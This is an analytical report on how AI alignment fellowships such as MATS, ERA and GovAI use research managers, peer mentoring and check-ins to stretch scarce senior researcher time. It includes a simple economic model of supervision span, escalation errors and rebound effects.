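# Research managers and delegated supervision as substitutes for senior researcher time in AI alignment

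## What supervision consists of and why senior time runs short

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent serious harm from AI. Most newcomers enter through fellowships, in which a junior researcher spends a few months on a project supervised by an experienced one. The largest for technical work is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which runs in Berkeley and London. Its call for applicants, *Summer 2026*, lists 120 places and 100 mentors for a main phase of 10 to 12 weeks, after which participants can apply for a further 6 to 12 months.

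A senior researcher here means someone who can choose good problems and judge results without supervision. A junior is a trainee, whom programmes call a scholar, fellow or mentee, and a mentor is the senior researcher responsible for the research content of the junior's project. Mentors and juniors may spend little time together. MATS tells juniors to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. A member of its London staff writes in *What I like about MATS and research management* that the default meeting is 30 minutes. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reviewed the winter 2023-24 round for MATS and found a median of two hours a week per junior and a mean of three, counting all communication and not only meetings.

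### The parts of supervision

Supervising someone's research involves several jobs, which one person usually does. McIntosh and Antes (2025), in *Evaluating and supporting leadership, management, and mentoring*, sort the duties of a research team's head into three roles: building a healthy culture, overseeing daily operations, and helping team members develop professionally. That division works for assessing a professor, but delegating parts of the work requires a finer one, because some tasks need more expertise than others.

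| Function | What the supervisor does | Need for a research expert |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Decides which question deserves several months of work | High |
| Designing experiments | Decides what to measure, what to compare it with, and which explanations the result could rule out | High, apart from routine engineering |
| Interpreting results | Tells a real effect from a bug or an artefact, and decides whether to go on | High |
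| Commenting on drafts | Checks that the evidence supports the claims; repairs structure and prose | High for the claims, low for the rest |
| Planning | Breaks the project into goals with dates | Moderate, since realistic estimates take experience |
| Accountability | Asks whether last week's work happened, and why not | Low |
| Resolving conflicts | Settles disputes among trainees, or between trainee and mentor | Low |
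| Wellbeing | Notices overwork, isolation or loss of confidence | Low, though it takes other skills |
| Career advice | Discusses jobs and grants; vouches for the trainee | Mixed |
| Logistics | Arranges computing, office space and paperwork | Low |

The right-hand column is a judgment that nobody has measured, but it roughly matches how programmes have split the work. In 2023 ERA, a Cambridge fellowship on risks to humanity's survival, had mentors adjust a project's scope, discuss its subject matter and comment on the output, while other staff followed progress and helped with obstacles. Most trainees found it considerably more valuable to discuss the substance of their project with their mentor than with those staff. The division was not strict, since most also found the staff's input on substance somewhat useful.

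Planning is partly technical and partly managerial. One ERA trainee's plan for the week relied on a software library having an implementation that it did not have. A supervisor who knows the tools may catch that immediately, while a good manager who doesn't can at least ask whether anyone has checked that the implementation exists.

Anyone well connected can give career advice such as how to apply for a grant, but references are harder to delegate. When MATS staff interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, the strongest hiring signal was direct experience of working with a candidate, or an endorsement from a trusted colleague who had that experience. A mentor who has delegated most of the contact with a researcher can presumably say less in such an endorsement.

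A mentor can be the wrong person to help a trainee with conflicts or wellbeing. Mentors at MATS evaluate their trainees for the extension phase and sometimes for outside funders, and Rocket and colleagues report that this makes trainees hesitate to tell mentors about problems. MATS gave this support role to a community manager and kept it separate from evaluation where it thought that was appropriate.

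The expert rows of the table all involve research taste, which MATS defines as good judgment about the direction and strategy of research. This includes deciding which questions and sub-questions to investigate, which hypotheses to consider, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress, how to present findings, and when to stop or change course. It also includes balancing risks, such as the risk that a safety project makes AI systems more powerful. MATS asked its trainees to rate their own taste on a ten-point scale. Someone at 1 needs significant guidance on direction. Someone at 5 can tell when they are stuck but may not find a direction that will yield good results. Someone at 8 can typically find and pursue fruitful directions alone, and someone at 10 could lead a research team. The 2025 MATS interviews describe taste as perhaps the most essential skill in technical safety work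 and the hardest to cultivate.

### Four substitutes for the senior researcher

Programmes and laboratories have four main ways of moving supervision away from the mentor.

A research manager supports a trainee's project alongside the mentor, through planning, accountability, coaching and some feedback on the research. At MATS, research managers meet most trainees and mentors every week.

Peer mentoring is guidance from people at the same career stage or slightly ahead, such as fellow trainees, alumni and postdocs. On some MATS projects, trainees meet briefly with each other every day and with their mentor once a week.

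A structured check-in is a regular meeting or written update with a fixed set of questions. In a MATS pilot in autumn 2023, for example, a staff member asked each trainee every week about progress, bottlenecks, computing needs and feedback for the mentor, then summarized the answers in a report.

A team lead works on a project and also directs the other researchers on it. The lead is close enough to the work to make many small technical decisions on the spot, so the senior researcher can set the direction of several projects at once.

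These arrangements can be combined, and a research manager often runs the check-ins. All four depend on escalation, which means passing a question up to the senior researcher when the person below cannot settle it. They save senior time only if some questions are settled without escalation, but escalating too few leaves expert questions to people who may answer them badly.

### The evidence for a shortage

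The most direct evidence of what researchers give up to mentor comes from the mentors of the winter 2023-24 MATS round. Rocket and colleagues asked them what they would give up to take one more trainee. Of the mentors, 95% said they would make less progress on their own projects, and 20% said they would have less time for their other trainees. Asked separately how they would have spent the winter without MATS, 74% said they would have worked on the same projects they pursued outside the programme, while 26% said they would have spent some of the time on projects they had no room for during it. Some would have mentored for a different programme, so part of the time would have gone to supervision anyway.

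MATS writes in its theory of change that "our limiting constraint is mentor time", and that it would therefore rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. It accepted 15% of 429 applicants that winter.

The figures deserve some caution because there were only about 20 mentors, so each answer moves a percentage by about five points. More importantly, the 95% includes every mentor who would lose research progress, whether they would lose an hour a month or a day a week. MATS was also short of money that winter, so most mentors received fewer trainees than they had asked for. They wanted more even though they knew an extra trainee would slow their own work. Mentor time was scarce, but for most mentors it was not yet what limited the number of trainees.

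Since then, the number of people seeking supervision has become very large relative to the size of the field. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026. Two years earlier, Rocket and colleagues had estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. The comparison is rough because the field has grown since then and the estimates come from different sources, but it seems unlikely that a group of that size could closely supervise several times its own number.

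Supervision remains scarce after the fellowship. The MATS interviews describe organisations that have funding but still cannot take on juniors, because each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number (the write-up gives no figure) before quality degrades. They instead hire people who need almost no supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set their own agenda. If many employers do this, fewer juniors get the supervised years they need to become supervisors, which helps prolong the shortage.

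Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, gave a similar account in a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Kidd argued that once a fast-growing organisation reaches a certain size, the main constraint on hiring is whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year at the time. Kidd had heard of managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 people under them, and believed that one person in the Anthropic team had 18. Half-hour weekly meetings with 18 people would take nine hours a week, in addition to the time spent reading drafts.

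The MATS interviewees mostly thought that AI tools increase the demand for senior time, even though the tools take over much of the coding that juniors used to need help with. Experienced engineers notice and correct poor design in AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite everything. The interviewees expected demand for junior execution work to fall within two to five years and demand for judgment to rise.

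These claims rest on fewer independent sources than the number of publications suggests. Kidd helped to direct the MATS interview study. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) grew out of a conversation with Kidd, although it reports that other leaders in the field say similar things. Zurek relies heavily on MATS material and warns that this could bias the picture. MATS trains juniors and employs research managers, so it has a stake in what is said about both. The closest to an independent source is *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* by BlueDot, which runs introductory courses. The managers BlueDot spoke to had most trouble finding people who could own and lead work independently. That fits a lack of supervisors, though employers with plenty of supervisors might well say the same.

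Supervision is not the only bottleneck. Internal limits on headcount kept some of the larger organisations in the MATS interviews from growing, although they had the capacity. 80,000 Hours calls research management a substantial bottleneck too, partly because people who care about AI safety tend to want to do the research themselves. But research managers can come from outside technical research. In *Research Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, MATS asks for two to five years' experience in some mix of project management, people management, research, policy work and mentoring, and does not require technical research experience. If such a person can do half of a mentor's job, the field gains even though good research managers are hard to find.

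### Whether mentoring costs as much as it seems

All of this assumes that an hour of mentoring is an hour lost to research. In *What is the right ratio between mentorship and direct work* (June 2022), Marius Hobbhahn asked the effective altruism community, from which much of AI safety grew, how senior people should divide their time. Amber Dawn replied that mentoring and research may not compete directly. Many people report that they can do only two to five hours of hard thinking a day, plus some work that needs less focus. Dawn suspected that this is why professors both teach and do research. On this view, a researcher who found the right balance could mentor a little and still do research at full capacity.

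The arithmetic supports the idea. In a 40-hour week, two to five hours of deep work a day leave 15 to 30 hours for everything else. A mentor with four trainees, at the MATS median of two hours each, would use eight of those hours. Dawn said the idea came from personal experience, not from being a senior researcher, and nobody in the discussion cited a study on it.

This is still hard to reconcile with the 95% of MATS mentors who expected an extra trainee to slow their progress. One reason may be that meetings break up research time. Ben Snodin pointed out in the same discussion that more meetings could be very disruptive for someone who has about two a week and the rest of their time free for research. An hour's call at eleven in the morning can spoil the best part of the day. Mentors' spare hours may also already be filled with hiring, email and managing staff. *Mentorship, Management, and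 Mysterious Old Wizards* argues more strongly that mentoring and management both trade off directly against other valuable work, and adds that people with more free time are less obviously qualified to mentor.

But the likeliest reason, to my reader's eye or anyone's who goes back to the table, is that the functions draw on different hours.

Supervision includes interpreting strange results, which is research and takes the same concentration, and checking whether people finished last week's tasks, which takes less. If Dawn is right about the second kind of work, the parts of supervision that are easiest to delegate also demand the least from the senior researcher, so delegating an hour of supervision may free up much less than an hour of research.

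Mentors also benefit from supervising. Those at MATS most often named helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. One said that a benchmarking project was getting done that otherwise would not have been. Another expected to take on two or three interns the next summer, but would have taken at most one or two without MATS. However, far fewer mentors found that the programme had advanced their own agenda than had expected it to, which Rocket and colleagues attribute mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much from ten weeks. Snodin also thought it surprisingly hard to hand simple tasks to a junior. The benefits therefore offset some of the hours that mentors spend on a trainee, but no one has measured how much.

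For each of the four substitutes, we therefore need to know how much senior time it frees, whether the senior researcher could have used those hours for research, and what happens to the research when someone with less taste takes over part of the guidance.

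## How much senior time delegation can free: a worked model

How much time a senior researcher gets back depends on how many questions still reach them and how long each one takes. Economists have a standard way of working this out. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) studied how a firm should divide up knowledge when it takes effort to match each problem with someone who can solve it. Garicano's answer was a hierarchy in which production workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the exceptional ones up to specialists. One expert can then serve many workers, because the workers solve most problems themselves.

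### The span of an expert

Suppose that every trainee runs into one problem per period. The people below the expert solve a share F of these problems and escalate the rest, a share of 1 − F. Each escalated problem takes up a fraction h of the time that the expert has for supervision in that period. With n trainees, the expert spends n × h × (1 − F) of the available time on their problems. The expert has no time left when this equals 1, so the largest number of trainees one expert can supervise (the expert's span) is

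n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

The span doubles every time the escalated share halves, so raising F from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles it, just as raising F from 0 to 0.50 does. In the model, this small improvement in a helper who already settles most questions multiplies the span by as much as adding a helper who settles half of them.

*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg) reports that early empirical studies confirmed many of the main implications of such models. The survey covers firms, wages and trade, so it is weak evidence about research supervision. The formula is still useful for bookkeeping, because anyone who uses it to claim that delegation saves time has to specify h and F.

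### A mentor with six hours a week

Take a mentor who has six hours a week for supervision and whose trainees need two hours each, the median that trainees reported to Rocket and colleagues for winter 2023-24. The six hours are an assumption, though a reasonable one. That round had 63 trainees and 20 to 23 mentors, depending on the count, or about three trainees per mentor. (The average hides a lot of variation: Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind took ten.)

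Suppose also that the two hours consist of eight 15-minute questions, so a trainee produces one question every eighth of a week. The mentor has 45 minutes for supervision in that time, so h = 15/45 = 1/3. If every question goes to the mentor, F = 0 and the span is three trainees.

If a research manager settles half of the questions, F is 1/2 and the span rises to six. A mentor who keeps the same three trainees gets 12 questions a week instead of 24, which saves three hours.

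The mentor doesn't keep all three hours, because they have to brief the manager and read the manager's reports. Say the mentor spends half an hour a week explaining priorities to the manager and ten minutes reading about each trainee. With three trainees, that takes an hour a week, so the net saving is two hours. Each trainee now takes 70 minutes of the mentor's time, in addition to the fixed half hour, so six hours cover 4.7 trainees rather than the six they would cover without this overhead.

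| Share of questions the manager settles (F) | Span by the formula | Span after briefing and reports | Hours saved per week with three trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manager | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 12 | 8.3 | 3.5 |

With these numbers, a manager has to settle a sixth of the questions before the mentor gains any time. A manager who settles a quarter saves the mentor about five hours over a ten-week programme, near the median of four hours that MATS mentors reported gaining.

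The briefing takes half an hour however many trainees a mentor has, so mentors with many trainees save the most time. If the manager settles half of the questions, a mentor with one trainee saves 20 minutes a week, while a mentor with six saves four and a half hours.

The two-hour figure is a shaky starting point because it describes mentoring with research managers already in place. Of the trainees who answered the final survey that winter, 92% had met with a research manager at least once. Mentors might have spent more than two hours had there been no managers, though most of the mentors who answered said they would probably not have spent the extra time themselves. F should count only the help that the mentor would otherwise have given. A manager who helps a trainee sleep better may do a great deal of good, but frees no senior time if the mentor would never have raised the subject.

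Group meetings also complicate the figure. One team of mentors at New York University offered a one-hour weekly meeting for each project, and each project had several trainees. If three trainees attend and each reports an hour with their mentor, those three reported hours took one hour of the mentor's time.

Other programmes publish similar numbers as guidance for applicants, not as measurements. MATS's *Program Overview* for winter 2024-25 lists about one to two hours a week of work with the mentor, plus more frequent messages. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) also offers one to two hours. In its call for mentors, SPAR, which Kairos runs, estimates that most mentors will spend 2 to 15 hours a week, depending on how many people they take on.

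The default of one 30-minute meeting a week, from the MATS staff member's 2026 account, covers only the scheduled meeting. The two-hour figure covers all communication and comes from a round more than two years earlier. A trainee today could have a half-hour meeting and still get two hours of the mentor's attention, so the figures don't show that mentors now spend a quarter of the time they used to. Using half an hour instead of two hours would greatly change the formula's result, because a mentor with six hours could then supervise 12 people without any manager.

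### Questions that should have gone up

In Garicano's basic model, people solve the problems they can and pass the rest upward. The model leaves out the common case of someone not realizing that a problem is beyond them. *The Turing Valley* (2024), which applies this kind of model to people working alongside AI systems, is slightly more realistic because it treats knowledge as tacit, so people find out whether they can solve a problem only by trying.

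In research, trying to solve a problem may not be enough, because people may not notice that they have failed. If a research manager explains away a strange result and the trainee accepts the explanation, both may believe they have dealt with it, whereas a mechanic who fails to repair a machine can see that it still doesn't run.

The manager in the earlier example settles 12 questions a week for three trainees and saves the mentor two hours net. If one of those questions needed the mentor and the manager answers it wrongly, the trainee builds on the wrong answer for a while, and the mentor then spends two hours working out what happened and replanning the experiments. The mentor could have answered the question in 15 minutes at the time. One such mistake a week cancels the two hours saved.

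More generally, let q be the number of questions per trainee per week and t the mentor's time per question in hours. Let e be the share of the manager's answers that should have come from the mentor, c the hours the mentor spends repairing each of them, and b the weekly hours of briefing and reading. The mentor's weekly saving is then

S = n × q × F × (t − e × c) − b

In the example, this is 3 × 8 × 1/2 × (0.25 − 2e) − 1 = 2 − 24e hours, which is zero when e = 1/12.

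Once e × c exceeds t, each additional question the manager takes on uses more of the mentor's time than it saves. If a miss takes the mentor two hours to repair and a question takes 15 minutes to answer, this happens when more than one in eight of the manager's answers is a miss. e will probably rise with F, because a manager who wants to settle more questions has to take on less suitable ones. A manager who settles half of the questions with one miss a fortnight saves the mentor an hour a week. If the same manager settles three quarters with two misses a week, the mentor loses half an hour a week compared with having no manager.

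The same ratio gives a rule for when to escalate. Asking the mentor takes 15 minutes of their time, while not asking takes two hours of it if the question turns out to need an expert. A manager who wants to save the mentor time should therefore ask whenever the chance that a question needs an expert is above one in eight. This means escalating many questions that the manager would have answered correctly, so a manager whose escalations all turn out to be necessary is probably escalating too little.

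The model counts only the wrong answers that somebody catches. If nobody notices a wrong answer, the mentor spends no time on it, so delegation appears to save the full amount of time even though the research gets worse. Hours saved are therefore a poor measure of success by themselves. They also leave out the trainee's time, and two weeks spent on a false lead is a fifth of a ten-week project.

*The Turing Valley* also considers knowledge with several dimensions, where each party can solve problems the other can't, instead of a single scale from easy to hard. The paper is about people and machines, but the point seems to fit research managers well. Many of them would handle a quarrel between two trainees better than the mentor would. Sorting questions by kind may therefore work better than asking the manager to judge how hard each one is. "Anything about what a result means goes to the mentor"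 is an easier rule to follow than "anything difficult goes to the mentor", although it will send the mentor some trivial questions and miss any that look like planning but depend on how to read a result.

### What gets lost between layers

Besides missed escalations, delegation can fail because guidance is lost on its way down. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this loss to explain why firms do not grow without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, describe control in this argument as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If α is the same at every step, the share of the original intentions that survives at the bottom of a hierarchy with L levels of people is α^(L − 1).

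If α is 0.9, a mentor who guides a trainee directly (two levels) gets 90% of what they intended. Adding a manager between them makes three levels and reduces this to 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

Williamson thought this would happen even where everyone wants the same thing, because the loss comes from repeating messages and not only from conflicting interests. His evidence was a set of experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one, 18 people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last version was recognisably a cat. Bartlett also noticed that participants were often quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important, so it may be risky to rely on a manager to say when a message has become unclear.

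The calculation overstates the problem for most fellowships. A research manager usually works alongside the mentor rather than between mentor and trainee, so only part of the guidance passes through the manager. If half of it does, the average in the example is 85.5%. Direct contact also lets the mentor correct errors. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could keep errors from building up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because, they argue, a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That seems right for a pure chain, but a trainee who hears a muddled version from the manager can still hear the original from the mentor.

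An extra layer can also help, because supervisors with fewer people can give each of them more time, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn point out. This should raise α at every step, so the net effect of adding a layer can be positive or negative. A mentor with 12 trainees and half an hour for each may convey less than a manager who has understood the mentor well and has two hours for each.

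How well an instruction survives delegation also depends on its type. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy*, a study of 215 departments based on 2,363 questionnaires, compared control over people's outputs with control over their behaviour. Control over outputs passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, but control over behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because local conditions determined it. If research is similar, "a draft with these three experiments by Friday" will survive being passed on by a research manager, but "be more suspicious of results that look this clean" may not. However, the departments were not research groups, and they were much larger than a fellowship with one manager and three trainees.

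### Where the freed hours go

Suppose delegation works, with no misses and little distortion, and the mentor has two spare hours a week. The mentor may spend them on research, or on more trainees, since applicants are waiting. A fourth trainee takes only 70 minutes a week. A fifth takes another 70, which brings supervision to six hours and 20 minutes a week, slightly more than before the manager arrived. Economists call this a rebound. When something takes less time or other resources, people do more of it, which cancels some or all of the saving.

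There are good reasons to expect it here. Rocket and colleagues argued that research management would increase the number of trainees each mentor could support in a better-funded round, where more mentors could have as many as they asked for. Even in winter 2023-24, two mentors exceeded their own stated maximum. MATS has since added an autumn cohort as part of a move to three fellowships a year, which it says is meant to expand capacity (MATS, 2026).

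Supervision of an extra trainee also often continues after the main programme. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) said that about 75% of trainees continue into the 6- to 12-month extension, with ongoing mentorship. On average, then, each extra trainee accepted for a summer adds 20 to 39 weeks of supervision after the main programme, although mentors tend to meet trainees less often during the extension.

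Additional trainees also create work for other experts. By January 2026 MATS had supported over 500 researchers, who had co-authored more than 160 papers, or roughly one paper for every three people. If three reviewers each spend four hours on a paper, every additional trainee creates about four hours of reading. Not all of the reviewers will be senior alignment researchers, but someone with judgment has to decide which papers matter, and the good ones get harder to find as the number of papers grows.

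Applications are probably the larger burden. Applications to the MATS fellowship have been growing 1.8-fold a year, according to Ryan Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders*. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions several programmes that receive thousands of applications per cohort, which leaves reviewers very little time for each. Mentors do some of this reading themselves. In winter 2023-24, MATS could afford coding tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants in empirical research, so mentors had to screen all the applications by hand to choose who would take one.

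Fellows apply for jobs when they finish. A reader's comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes hiring organisations sorting through ever more applications, some prepared with AI. Delegated supervision did not cause most of this growth, but it does add fellowship graduates to the applicants, and each of them will want a reference from their mentor.

Programmes can also delegate some of the reading. In winter 2023-24, for example, ten MATS alumni graded the trainees' research plans. The same calculation then applies, with new values for F and the miss rate.

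### Whether more trainees are the point

A programme director could accept this argument and still see the rebound as the intended result. If the aim is to have more supervised researchers, a mentor who works the same six hours and supervises more people is a success. The relevant measure would then be senior time per trainee. In the example, a mentor without a manager spends six hours supervising three people, or two hours each. With a manager who settles half of the questions, the mentor spends five hours and ten minutes supervising four people, or about one hour and 18 minutes each.

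The case for this aim rests on how many good people the field turns away. *Industrializing a small field* (2026) summarises Boyd Kane's argument that fellowships reject more than 95% of qualified applicants because mentor capacity does not scale. That figure looks too high. The discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders* puts the MATS acceptance rate for summer 2025 at 4.3% of all applicants and about 7% of those who completed every stage. Kane's figure is only right if nearly all applicants are qualified, which is hard to believe when entering the process takes an hour or two. Still, the acceptance rate was 33% in summer 2022, and it would be surprising if none of the 93% who completed every stage in 2025 and were rejected could have done useful work.

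The main objection in the same discussion is that a programme can produce more of the wrong thing. One commenter thought the median MATS participant had become clearly worse as cohorts grew, and that by the end half of them could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd replied that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all gone up. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth rounds saw a slight decline, with fewer standouts but also fewer very incompetent people. These accounts are compatible if selection has improved for technical skill and worsened for understanding of the problem. Another commenter argued that multiplier effects are easy to overestimate, since the people a programme brings in often drift towards easier, useless problems. This is a real worry for delegation, because noticing that drift is the sort of thing a mentor does, and delegation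 gives each trainee less of the mentor's time.

Extra trainees could eventually make up for the senior time they use by becoming mentors. This appears as a goal in the MATS interviews with hiring managers. Suppose one extra trainee in ten later mentors for six hours a week in one ten-week programme a year. That averages six hours of mentoring a year per extra trainee. The original mentor spent nearly 12 hours on each extra trainee in the main phase, so making up that time would take two years of such mentoring. If one in fifty became a mentor instead, it would take almost ten years.

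There seems to be no shortage of people willing to mentor. Mentor applications to MATS are growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than trainee applications, but MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 round. Whether the extra trainees eventually save as much senior time as they use depends on how many of them become mentors MATS would accept.

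## Research managers: what they take over and where they stop

A research manager's day-to-day work and understanding of research determine how many of a trainee's questions the manager can settle. In *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes describes working as a research manager at MATS in London from the start of 2025. Holmes had studied aerospace engineering and then spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance. The account mostly covers trainees in the MATS extension, so it may not match the main programme in Berkeley.

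### A week with one trainee

Holmes met each trainee for about 30 minutes a week. They discussed how the project and the trainee were doing, reviewed new results and planned the next experiments. Holmes also looked for flaws in the trainee's proposals. They set goals for the following week and prepared for the trainee's meeting with the mentor by working out what the trainee was unsure about and what they needed from the mentor.

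Follow-up took about another hour per trainee, though the time varied a lot from week to week. Holmes commented on drafts of project plans, blog posts and papers, tidied meeting notes for the mentor, read applications for jobs and grants, and sorted out practical problems. Some trainees wanted much less help, and for them the relationship was little more than a weekly progress check.

The half-hour meeting is harder to run than the list of topics suggests. Avery Griffin, a former manager who contributed to a MATS recruitment post, had to find out in it how a trainee was doing, including what they were thinking but not saying.

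Managers also work directly for the mentors. Holmes lists writing short progress updates (with anything sensitive removed), helping trainees prepare demonstrations, planning for deadlines, and running project-management sessions for a mentor's group. The aim was to let mentors and trainees use their time together for research.

A research manager who can't answer any research questions could still save the mentor time by helping the trainee prepare for their meetings. A trainee who arrives knowing exactly what to ask might need five minutes of the mentor's time instead of 15.

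The meeting and follow-up take a manager an hour and a half per trainee each week, or four and a half hours for a mentor with three trainees. If this saves the mentor two hours, as in the earlier example, each senior hour saved takes more than two hours of a manager's time. That is worthwhile only if managers are easier to find than mentors.

In the MATS post, Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, assumes that each manager has about six trainees. At Holmes's rate, six trainees would take up nine hours of a manager's week, not counting work for mentors. By the end, Holmes spent less than half the week on research management for trainees and mentors, and the rest on supervising other managers and on projects such as finding a new office, setting up catering and organising research talks.

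### How programmes draw the line

In 2023, ERA accepted trainees who had no mentor, so its managers started work before the mentors did, helping those trainees refine their proposals and find suitable supervisors. The managers also had trainees write a theory of change, an account of how the research would eventually reduce risk. This took one to three hours of meetings per trainee and another hour or two of reading. The document was useful when a project changed direction, because the trainee could go back and see which assumption had failed.

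Once the fellowship began, the manager held a one-hour meeting with each trainee every week and spent half an hour preparing for it. The manager might also spend up to half an hour a week commenting on text or faulty code, up to an hour discussing ideas and careers, and up to an hour and a half chatting in the office and on Slack. The total was between 1.5 and 4.5 hours per trainee per week. Over an eight-week fellowship, the manager spent between 15 and 43 hours on each trainee, including earlier work on the proposal and one to two hours on the finished output. The top figure is probably too high for a typical case, since few trainees can have used the maximum in every category.

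ERA's managers usually lacked specialist knowledge of the trainee's topic. They scoped projects by asking open-ended questions, working from the trainee's proposal, and sending the trainee to people who knew more.

MATS defines the limits of the role less sharply. Jeffrey Heninger, another manager in the MATS post, says that some trainees benefit most from discussing the technical details of their topic, others from help with scheduling, and others from talking to someone about the stress of the programme. Managers also differ. In an exercise MATS staff have used, each manager divides 15 skill points among the main parts of the job. Holmes put six into people management, four into research supervision, three into project management and two into life coaching, and says that colleagues' answers looked very different.

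The four points for research supervision cover what Holmes calls "pseudo-mentorship": advice on whether a direction is tractable, whether it serves the goals of AI safety, and which experiments to run. Most of this guidance still came from mentors, although managers had more scope to give it in the extension. MATS's October 2026 advertisement invites managers to build on a strength in theory, engineering, management or communication, and says that some have become co-authors of the papers they supported. So a mentor at MATS can't tell from the job title which questions to hand over to a manager. A former engineer may be able to review a trainee's code, but a former coach probably can't.

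GovAI, an AI policy think tank with offices in London and Washington, describes the split in its job advertisements. In *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* (2026), the manager has "primary ownership" of making sure that trainees set clear goals and timelines, while the supervisor (GovAI's word for the mentor) has primary responsibility for feedback on the work. The roles overlap somewhat, since managers also comment on research plans and drafts. Each London manager meets 10 to 15 trainees a week. *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* describes the same division, with about 10 trainees per manager.

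Fifteen trainees would take 22.5 hours of a manager's week at Holmes's rate, which is possible, but 67.5 hours at ERA's maximum. A manager with that many trainees must either spend a little time helping each one or concentrate on a few.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) sets out the limits of the role most explicitly. In *Research Manager, AI Safety* (2026), CBAI tells applicants that they will not set research directions or objectives, which are up to mentors and trainees. The manager can still be quite involved in the research, helping with debugging, data analysis and experiment design. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, gives its managers a narrower role. In the summer 2026 round, each trainee met weekly with a mentor and had weekly support from a manager on scoping, obstacles and career planning.

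| Programme | Manager's part in the project | What the mentor keeps | Manager's load |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Anything from coaching to some research supervision | Most research guidance | About 6 trainees |
| ERA, 2023 | Scoping, weekly goals, comments on drafts and code | Subject expertise | 1.5 to 4.5 hours per trainee per week |
| GovAI, London | Goals, timelines, some comments on plans and drafts | Main feedback on the work | 10 to 15 trainees |
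| CBAI | Obstacles, methods, data analysis | Direction and objectives, with the trainee | 70% of a full-time post |
| Pivotal Research, 2026 | Scoping and obstacles | Weekly research meeting | Weekly support for each trainee |

Outside fellowships, the title "research manager" can mean a different job. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, advertised for a research manager on its alignment team. The person hired would line-manage complexity theorists, game theorists and machine-learning scientists, and recruit more of them. The institute wanted hands-on experience with large language models and a strong academic record, such as several papers singled out at top conferences. Someone with that background could settle many questions that a fellowship's manager would have to escalate. The institute also hires people to keep research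 programmes on schedule, but it used the title "technical programme manager" for one such post, advertised on its cyber team in August 2026.

GovAI has used the title "research manager" for two jobs. It has research managers for its fellowships, and in 2025 it advertised for one to support its own researchers by allocating mentors, running onboarding for new staff and organising internal seminars. Evidence that one kind of research manager helps is therefore weak evidence about another.

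### The second layer

As MATS grew, it needed people to manage its research managers. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2026) describes a post that initially involves leading three or four research managers, who together support roughly 20 to 64 trainees. With four managers, that would be 5 to 16 trainees each.

Senior managers meet each of the research managers they supervise every week to review trainees' progress and give advice. They also meet the research director or the London director weekly to ask for resources and point out trainees and projects at risk. Some still look after trainees themselves. Holmes, who became a senior manager, handled questions that other managers escalated about their trainees and mentors, and ran a weekly session where the London team discussed difficult cases with names removed.

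The extra layer takes experienced managers away from trainees. Holmes had half as many trainees after the promotion. If a manager with six trainees gives up three of them to lead three new managers with six each, the four managers support 21 trainees instead of 24. The loss is small if the new managers get better advice as a result.

However, the second layer, made up of senior managers, doesn't add much research judgment. MATS asks senior managers for at least three years of management experience, two years in a technical industry and a working knowledge of the branches of AI safety. Research experience in the field is desirable but not essential. A manager who is stuck on a research question still has to go to the mentor, while the senior manager helps with problems involving people.

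Some problems are easy to send to the wrong person. A trainee who misses their weekly goals three times in a row may be exhausted or disorganised, which a senior manager may know how to handle. The trainee's hypothesis may also be false, so that every experiment comes out wrong. A manager who can't interpret the experiments may see a productivity problem in both cases, and may get back advice about productivity.

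### Who can do the job

People who hire research managers disagree about how much research the managers need to know. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours said that great research managers often don't need to be great researchers, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all excel at the job. MATS research managers said in a recruitment post that being friendly and supportive isn't enough without any technical background, and that managers need relevant knowledge and research experience to give helpful feedback. Holmes found that a deep technical understanding of a trainee's work often wasn't necessary.

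Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the three are talking about different things. Someone with a physics degree and some research experience, who isn't a great researcher and doesn't understand the details of a particular trainee's project, would satisfy all three. 80,000 Hours also asks for some familiarity with AI safety research. When asked in a comment what would-be managers should check about themselves, Holmes named a broad understanding of the research landscape and an interest in keeping up with it, so that they can see where each project fits.

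80,000 Hours and the MATS managers still disagree about someone like an executive coach with a general interest in AI safety, whom 80,000 Hours would consider hiring and the managers apparently wouldn't. MATS's own hiring criteria are closer to those of 80,000 Hours, since its job advertisement accepts a degree in the social sciences and doesn't require technical research experience. Some of this flexibility makes sense because MATS also trains people in AI governance.

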